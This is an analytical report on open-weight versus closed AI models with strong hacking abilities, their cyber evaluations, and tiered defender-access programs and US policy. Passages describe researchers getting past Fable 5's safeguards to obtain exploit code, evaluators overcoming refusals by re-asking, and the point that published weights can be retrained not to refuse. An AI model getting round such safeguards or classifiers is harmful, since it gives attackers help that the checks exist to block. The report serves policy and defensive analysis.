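Measures of general ability give similar averages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each model can complete. But a particular model's general ability can be a very poor guide to its hacking ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights came out. Its hacking ability was much further behind that of the best models at the time.

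AISI and CAISI tested K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told where each flaw is and has to build a working exploit, with credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the target, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and K3 achieved for none.

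On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They called the results preliminary, partly because they ran only a few tests. The simulated network also has nobody defending it, and the evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards, which a member of the public could not do.

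The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for K3's uneven abilities. This is plausible because a hosted model that refuses to write exploits produces few for a copy to learn from. A distilled model could then replace the hosted one for ordinary programming but be much less useful for attacks. The security company Irregular was more impressed by K3 in its own tests. On one set of long hacking scenarios, every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve some early in 2026. K3 has now solved some too, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that its gap with closed models on such tasks may be shrinking.

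#### A rival closed model within weeks

Attackers don't have to wait for open weights if another company offers a similar hosted model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, the month of the announcement, AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in cyber ability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. According to a review by the research organization Epoch AI, skeptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview soon pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests.

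The two models were less closely matched on "The Last Ones", where GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Even so, on some tasks, restricting Mythos Preview alone kept a unique capability out of general circulation for weeks at most. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so it was a worse substitute for an attacker than a private copy would have been.

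#### Kimi K3.1 Pro after filtering

Moonshot tried to make its next open model less useful to attackers. It noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at finding and exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general programming tasks.

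Moonshot then compared the unfiltered and released versions of K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 succeeded on 33.3% in the same test. Filtering removed 9.5 of the more than 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro had gained over K3, so the released model is still far better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

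Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objected that outsiders couldn't check this, because the comparison used the company's internal test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) supplied outside evidence in December, reporting that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a difference too small to mean much. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

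| Open-weight model | AISI test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, but open models are now much more dangerous. In July, AISI had warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By November, one open model had reached the level of Mythos Preview's successor on these networks.

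### Why a release lag is not a waiting time

AISI's four to seven months is a release lag, the time from the publication of a closed model to the publication of a comparable open one. Commey's formula uses the attackers' average wait. Each attacker's wait runs from the day a developer decides to withhold its model to the day that particular attacker can use something equivalent, so the release lag should not be put into the formula as the average wait.

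Attackers may have a much shorter wait if they steal a copy of the model or bypass a hosted model's safeguards, since neither requires published weights. The wait may also be longer, because attackers still need hardware to run the weights they download. Commey points out that Moonshot recommended running K3 on at least 64 specialized AI processors, which most criminals don't have. They can rent the model from a hosting company instead, but then they depend on a provider that might notice them.

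The price of running a model affects who will try to attack with it. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on "The Last Ones", but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at that price.

The result depends heavily on how long attackers are assumed to wait for a substitute. Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights for three months. If the average wait is five months, the exponential formula gives a 55% chance that attackers still have no substitute when the three months end. The chance is 22% if the average wait is two months and 85% if it is eighteen months. A developer can't tell from the public evidence on release lags which of these averages is closest for a given group of attackers.

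The exponential assumption is doubtful for this route. If open models usually catch up after four to seven months, an attacker who is waiting for one has little chance of getting it in the first month and a much better chance in the fifth. When a rival publishes weights, every attacker and defender can download them on the same day. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, and acknowledges that this rules out such shared events. A designer who expects a rival's release should treat it as a likely date that affects everyone, rather than include it in each group's separate average.

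#### Models that are already behind the frontier

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. This makes sense for a model at the frontier, but open-weight models have generally been behind the frontier when their developers published them. For a developer considering a delay, this means attackers may already have a substitute on the day the proposed window would begin.

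Whether withholding weights delays attackers can depend on the task, as it did with K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own exploit test, according to Constantin, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro. If that test is a fair guide, withholding K3.1 Pro's weights would hardly have delayed anyone who wanted help writing exploits. But no earlier open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so withholding the weights could still have delayed attackers who wanted an AI model to carry out a whole intrusion.

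During the twelve days when the public could use K3.1 Pro but not download it, withholding the weights delayed only attackers who needed a private copy or were afraid of being watched. It could have delayed other attackers only if Moonshot had also limited access to the hosted version.

Defenders may have substitutes too. A security team that had been using Mythos 5 since the summer would have learned little from early access to K3.1 Pro in October. The teams that could have benefited were those that had no access to a comparable closed model or needed to run one on their own machines. If a model is behind the frontier, giving early access to the same well-connected companies that are already in the closed models' access programs does little for defenders, even if holding back the weights delays attackers.

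### The case for open weights, and the attackers it leaves out

Supporters of open weights argue that models shouldn't be withheld at all, because substitutes exist. The best-known statement of their position is the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia published on July 24, 2026, with 25 initial signatories. These included the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, which all have experience defending software. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 235 by August. Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

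The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Someone can break into the company that hosts it, or the model can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If society depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Teams that no developer would have thought to invite can also search open models for flaws.

Commey's model gives that last point some support. Additional maintainers know programs, languages and local systems that a few large recipients would not cover, however often they ran the same model. Safeguarded open release was the best option in 26.8% of settings when the value of this wide participation was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 60.4% when it was in the highest quarter. But Commey warns that more users improve safety only if they put protection in place, and the letter gives no figures on whether they do.

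Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and others sell services built around such models. Companies that sell hosted access have an equally clear incentive on the other side, since they earn more if customers can't download an equivalent model. Neither side's preference is good evidence about security.

Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, called for safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter control of advanced chips and an end to industrial-scale distillation, but not for a ban on open weights. The chip and distillation measures would make it harder for rivals to produce substitutes, so withholding a model would delay attackers for longer. The signatories warn against sweeping restrictions on distillation, which they regard as a normal way to improve a model. They and Amodei do agree that a restriction doesn't bind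 people who can get models elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that he accepted a US ban on Chinese models would achieve little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Some attackers won't look for a substitute if the model is withheld. This is the best reply to the argument from substitutes, which is mostly about states and organized criminals. A teenager who would never steal weights or set up false accounts might still use a capable model that is free to download and will assist with attacks. Withholding the model could delay such people until someone else publishes an equivalent, even if every intelligence agency already has one.

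Default safeguards are meant to stop this group, and they are why safeguarded release does so well in Commey's comparison. In the main set of runs, they prevent between 30% and 85% of opportunistic misuse. Recent open models fall well short of that in hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. According to AIAIAI.FYI, K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI needed no trick to make it cooperate. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got around this by asking again. For hacking, these releases look more like Commey's minimally restricted weights than like safeguarded release. Minimally restricted weights were the best option in only 6.8% of settings.

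This doesn't prove that withholding the next model would help much, because opportunistic attackers can already download the current ones. The benefit depends on how much more the next model would let them do. Commey lists six quantities that a release decision needs and that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers enabled only by easy public access, the harm they would cause, and the waiting times of sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders.

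A designer can still make the test concrete by listing, for each group of attackers and each dangerous ability, the substitutes that exist today, a range of dates for the next one, and what the new model would add before then. If sophisticated attackers already have an equivalent and opportunists would gain little over what they can download, holding back the weights creates no delay for defenders to use. If either group would gain a lot, the designer next needs to find out whether the chosen defenders could use the delay.

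## Admitting defenders: how Anthropic and OpenAI have done it

A developer that holds a model back has to choose who may use it in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI have been making that choice for their strongest hacking models since early 2026. Anthropic began by inviting about 50 organizations, while OpenAI began by taking applications and checking applicants' identities. The two programs have since grown more alike. Neither ends in open weights, but anyone planning to give defenders early access will need an admission procedure, and these are the two best documented.

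### Project Glasswing's invited partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and opened it only to participants in a new program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

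Partners used the model mainly to search their own code for flaws, through Anthropic's programming interface or Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. The list price was $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Split evenly among the first 50 or so organizations, the credits would come to about $2 million each, but they also had to cover later participants.

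The contracts included confidentiality terms, which partners had asked for because they worried about becoming targets if their weaknesses became known. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with, among others, regulators, open-source maintainers and security teams at other companies.

Access was largely by invitation. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic was still working on a formal program for deciding who got its less restricted models.

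On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), some worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that the first group had not covered well. Many were vendors whose code other organizations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the company did not specify them.

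The main criterion was how much damage an attack on the partner's code could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water utility would rarely meet that criterion, although the company that makes its control software might. This is a sensible way to choose who should fix shared software, but it leaves out defenders whose problems are in their own systems.

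Outsiders can't check how consistently Anthropic applied the criterion. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

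### One model, several levels of access

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as a particularly important safeguard. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get past. The blocked requests included searches for vulnerabilities.

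Anthropic then looked for ways to give defenders the model's results without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. From August 21, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. A person had to approve each fix. Customers paid the usual price for tokens. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, so that a hospital, for example, could benefit from the model through a tool it already had.

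Some defenders do need to steer the model themselves, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for them. It originally gave vetted security teams fewer refusals from the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the program would have three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1, and invited security teams to apply for the one that suited their work. A commentary by claudenews, *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (2026), lists the tiers as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Its examples of users are an analyst hunting for malware, a consultant who breaks into clients' systems with permission, and a team testing a flight system.

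Access usually comes with logging. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. According to claudenews, organizations in the October program must also accept data retention, with exceptions for some customers and models. One reason to monitor a trusted customer's traffic is that someone else may be using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that criminals have stolen business customers' login details, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

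Banks and hospitals may be unwilling or unable to let an AI company store their data. To address this, Anthropic planned to keep the data needed for detecting misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls, starting in stages from the autumn. In September it promised eligible customers the use of Fable 5 with no data retention until this storage was ready. If customer-controlled storage works, an open-weight developer could use it for the hosted part of a defender-first window.

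### Eighteen days in June

Three days after the June 9 release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

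Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American defenders, whom the order did not name. Anthropic said its other models would be unaffected, so partners who still had the older Mythos Preview should have been able to keep using it.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. By this account, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already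 get. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its reasoning in comparable detail.

Defenders got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed its release to "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over other partners, at home and abroad, when the export controls on Fable 5 ended on June 30. The interruption lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary programming requests more often.

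The reported bypass affected Fable 5's safeguards, but the vetted users of Mythos 5 also lost access to their model. If a similar interruption happened during a 90-day window, defenders would lose weeks of work. The developer should decide beforehand whether to postpone the release if defenders lose days. Recording each recipient's country and its users' nationalities at admission would also help, because an order covering some of them would not have to cut off everyone.

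### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, two months before Glasswing. The company's safeguards were getting in the way of legitimate security work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or an intruder. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed to tell them apart partly by checking who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program. All users were still barred from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits, mainly for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

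A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests and could analyze compiled programs without their source code. Only the program's highest tiers got this model, starting with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit use without data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it knew less about who was using the model and why.

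Two examples in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) show how the tiers differ in practice. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

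OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It had trained the Cyber version mainly to say yes more often.

A stolen account could give an attacker all of this. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with logins that resist phishing, the theft of login details through fake messages or websites. Organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

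### Daybreak Blue and Red

In June, OpenAI brought trusted access and several security products together under the name Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On August 10 it divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work", according to OpenAI's description, quoted in The Stack. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security.

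| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer refusals | Users who verified their identity |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted vendors, organizations and researchers in the highest tiers |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, as a limited preview |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red, with a further requirement |

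A company applies for the tier that fits its needs. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue for approved work on their own systems. Red needs a separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement beyond that. Governments have their own application form. Individuals go through checks of their eligibility, identity and account security.

Admission to Blue makes little difference to some kinds of work. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of them, the version available through Blue to 2%, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. Blue may still be enough for a team reviewing its own code, since the test covered more aggressive work. A team that has to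 prove a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it would need Red. The developer should try the model on the recipients' real tasks before a defender-first window opens, or the recipients may spend the first weeks asking for a different tier.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, its next general model, because it passed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. At launch, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use all of its cyber abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted-access program, but OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI planned to admit more users through Blue once it was satisfied with how the model behaved.

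GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI says the model is better at finding and fixing flaws and is trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits, a hundred times the February amount. Critical-infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply for subsidized access, but *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither money nor access.

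### Whom to admit

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different views of who should decide which defenders get access. OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria, and checks that a computer could eventually carry out. Anthropic chose the defenders itself, starting with organizations whose software mattered to the most people.

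Inviting defenders works well when a developer needs to move quickly and knows who can write the fixes. Apple, for example, doesn't need to show that many people use its software. But an invited list depends on whom the developer knows, and an organization that isn't on it has no obvious way to show that it should be. Open criteria give it a way to do so, and let the developer admit far more people if most of the checking is automatic.

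An identity check can confirm an applicant's name, but not whether that person will use the model responsibly or fix anything with it. For this reason, OpenAI adds monitoring and stricter checks at higher tiers. A record of shipping security fixes, which linux-distros asks of its members, would be a better test of usefulness than proof of identity.

Accountability is one reason to admit organizations rather than individuals. A company can sign a contract, control its employees' accounts and lose business if it breaks the rules. Fewer of these controls apply to an individual researcher. But an organizations-only rule excludes freelance researchers and is awkward for software that a few volunteers maintain without a company. OpenAI has admitted both organizations and individuals from the start.

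How many defenders to admit depends on what they will do. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants in Glasswing were one in a thousand. That proportion understates the program's reach, because a patch from Microsoft or Apple also protects people outside the program. It is a fairer measure for systems that only their owners can fix.

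Volunteer maintainers are the hardest group to serve through an access program. Their code may run inside thousands of products, but they have no security department to apply on their behalf. Anthropic's $4 million in donations at launch was much less than its $100 million in credits. In August it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source projects find and patch flaws. By April, OpenAI's free scanning program had reached over 1,000 open-source projects, and selected maintainers could also get OpenAI's security tool and credits.

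Credits pay for use of the model but don't give maintainers more time, and many projects already receive more reports than they can handle. If a developer admits both large vendors and volunteers, the vendors will probably find many flaws in code the volunteers maintain. A fair arrangement would require the vendors to send a tested patch with each report.

### Five questions for a public access policy

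Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that AI developers should not settle this privately. They want a public process, which they call "Responsible Advanced Access", modeled on coordinated disclosure. Comcast runs infrastructure and might benefit from clearer rules, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their five questions are still a good checklist.

| Question | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's program |
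|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Mostly organizations whose code could cause catastrophic harm if attacked | Verified individuals and approved organizations, with stricter checks for stronger tiers |
| What must participants do? | Meet security requirements and use the model for defense | Work only on authorized systems, secure their accounts and follow usage rules |
| How does access grow? | From about 50 organizations in April to about 200 in June | From ordinary models with fewer refusals to Cyber models for smaller groups |
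| Who coordinates? | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Mainly OpenAI |
| Who defines the rules? | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Aspen Digital's recommendations go further than either program. It says eligibility should depend on risk, and applicants should be able to see the criteria and the procedure. Participants should test systematically, share their findings promptly and coordinate with others in their sector. Access should widen in phases, so that repairs can start before the capability spreads. It suggests that existing bodies, such as the councils that link US agencies with each critical sector, could coordinate this work. It also asks for published penalties for misuse.

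OpenAI's program does better on eligibility, because an outsider can at least find the form and see the tiers. Both programs do poorly on the last two questions. Each developer admits users, writes the rules and decides whether someone has broken them. An excluded applicant has nobody independent to appeal to. The government has influenced some decisions, but this did not make the criteria more public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions one example, a government request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

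The paper warns of three problems if developers keep choosing in private who gets early access. No company knows all the technology that telephone networks, power grids and banks use, so some sectors will be missed. Companies that are left out will suspect favoritism, and those that are admitted may win customers because of their access. And a developer that hands out a capability faster than recipients can absorb it may slow repairs. The second problem would be worse in a defender-first window, since a security company admitted early could advertise protection against a model that its competitors had never tried.

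A developer could answer all five questions on one public page before the window opens. It could publish the criteria without publishing the list of recipients, which an attacker could use to pick targets.

### The dispute over who gets in

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that tiered access favors big companies and slows everyone else's defense. It points out that Glasswing and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber rollout favored many of the same well-known firms. Large firms can afford lawyers and lobbyists to get into such programs and then help set the industry's standards. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* called selective access a new "power center" in the field.

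R Street's remedy is to give access to anyone willing to pay. Its best argument is that a bank has an advantage over an attacker with the same model, because the bank can search its private source code and the attacker usually can't. It also cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the relevant code from FreeBSD, an operating system, and all eight spotted the flaw that Mythos Preview had made famous. If attackers already have such models, restricting a stronger one mostly hurts the defenders who are kept out.

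But Aisle's test skipped a hard part of the job, which is finding the flawed code in a whole operating system. Recognizing a flaw is easier once someone has picked out the code that contains it. R Street's own figures also show a gap between the models. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the older, publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The bank's advantage also depends on someone fixing what the model finds, which broad access doesn't ensure.

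O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that independent maintainers fare worst, because companies that can afford the contracts get the model while the open-source projects their products depend on get bug reports. O'Shei accepts that a head start for some defenders is welcome. The complaint about maintainers is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which offers them free scanning and credits, though these are not the same as access to GPT-6 Cyber.

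Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, make a different criticism, probably a more important one for anyone designing an early-access window. They mainly argue that giving a hospital or port authority a login and some credits won't make it secure. The organization also needs staff who can supervise the tool and fit it into old systems without stopping the service. Such organizations struggle to hire those people, and security vendors have little reason to build products for a small, fragmented market. Ee and Kraprayoon still support restricted access as a way to gain time, though they note that Glasswing's first group consisted largely of big US firms.

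Ee and Kraprayoon propose first choosing the defenders that matter most, either because they reach many others or because their failure would do the most harm. Developers, national laboratories and operators would then turn the model into tools suited to each setting and test them on simulated control systems before using them on real ones. Engineers would go to hospitals and utilities to install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon expect governments to pay for much of this, since the market won't. They cite a US program that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

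Anthropic and OpenAI have partly accepted these criticisms. In June, Anthropic agreed that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and promised to shift its support towards those steps. It said wider access would have to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that prevented the public from using it for most security work, so the release helped excluded defenders less than its timing suggests. The August tools and October tiers addressed the criticisms more fully.

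OpenAI has responded by widening its criteria and working through security vendors. According to Axios, it now lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks use its models in products and services for their customers. A small hospital that would never apply to OpenAI can therefore use the models through these vendors. But the hospital has to be able to afford the vendor, and the vendors are the same large firms that critics say the programs favor.

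### What changes when a window ends in open weights

These programs show that a developer can recruit defenders quickly. Anthropic invited about 200 organizations in two months, and OpenAI aimed for thousands of verified individuals. An open-weight developer could copy the programs' forms, account rules and logging arrangements while its model is still hosted.

These programs don't show that the people admitted would have been ready by a deadline. Anthropic invited the power companies, water companies and hospitals' suppliers on June 2 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9. Seven days was tolerable only because Fable 5 refused most hacking requests, which protected the newcomers while they kept working. If the weights had been published on June 9, many of the newcomers would still have been completing security checks.

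Publishing the weights would also remove the access tiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it refused, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse, so publication in effect gives top-tier access to everyone who downloads the model. When Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could turn the model off that evening and bring it back with a better classifier. If the weights had been published, the report would have led only to a warning.

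Companies that host their models also have a financial reason to give defenders free credits. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, so a defender who gets free credits now may become a paying customer later. Once an open-weight developer releases its model, defenders can stop paying the developer and run the model themselves or rent it elsewhere. The developer would have less reason to spend $100 million on them, and a smaller company might not have the money.

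No one yet knows how much safer early access made the defenders who received it. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But partners such as Apple and Google already had excellent security teams, and there was no comparable group without the model to measure them against. Partners also kept their access after the first few months, so they never had to finish by a fixed date. Glasswing therefore offers almost no evidence about whether early access would help a county hospital with three IT staff and ninety days before the weights are published.

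## What governments can arrange, and the gap for open models

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets early access to their models. A government could do parts of this better. It has some idea which utilities and banks are the ones whose failure would hurt the country most, it can pay for defenders who will never be good customers, and it may be able to make a developer delay a release. The United States has had an official, voluntary scheme for early access since summer 2026, but people briefed on it told reporters that it leaves out open models.

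### The steps in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials until August 1 to produce a test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures how good an AI model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, designates models above a certain threshold as "covered frontier models". Both the test and the threshold are classified. Since only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

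The framework then lets a developer go through these steps:

| Step | Who can use the model | Time the order allows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer | Not specified |
| The government gets access | The developer and federal agencies | Up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners get access | Also the partners, whom the developer and the government choose together | Not specified |
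| Wider release | Whoever the developer decides | Not specified |

The order's 30 days give federal agencies time with a model before it is released to "other trusted partners". The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the next stage as a narrower release to partners in place of an immediate public one. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, adds that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. If a developer gave agencies access on March 1 and they used the full period, partners could start on March 31. The order doesn't specify how many days partners would have before everyone else, which is what someone designing a defender-first window would most want to know.

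An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed longer government access, up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it.

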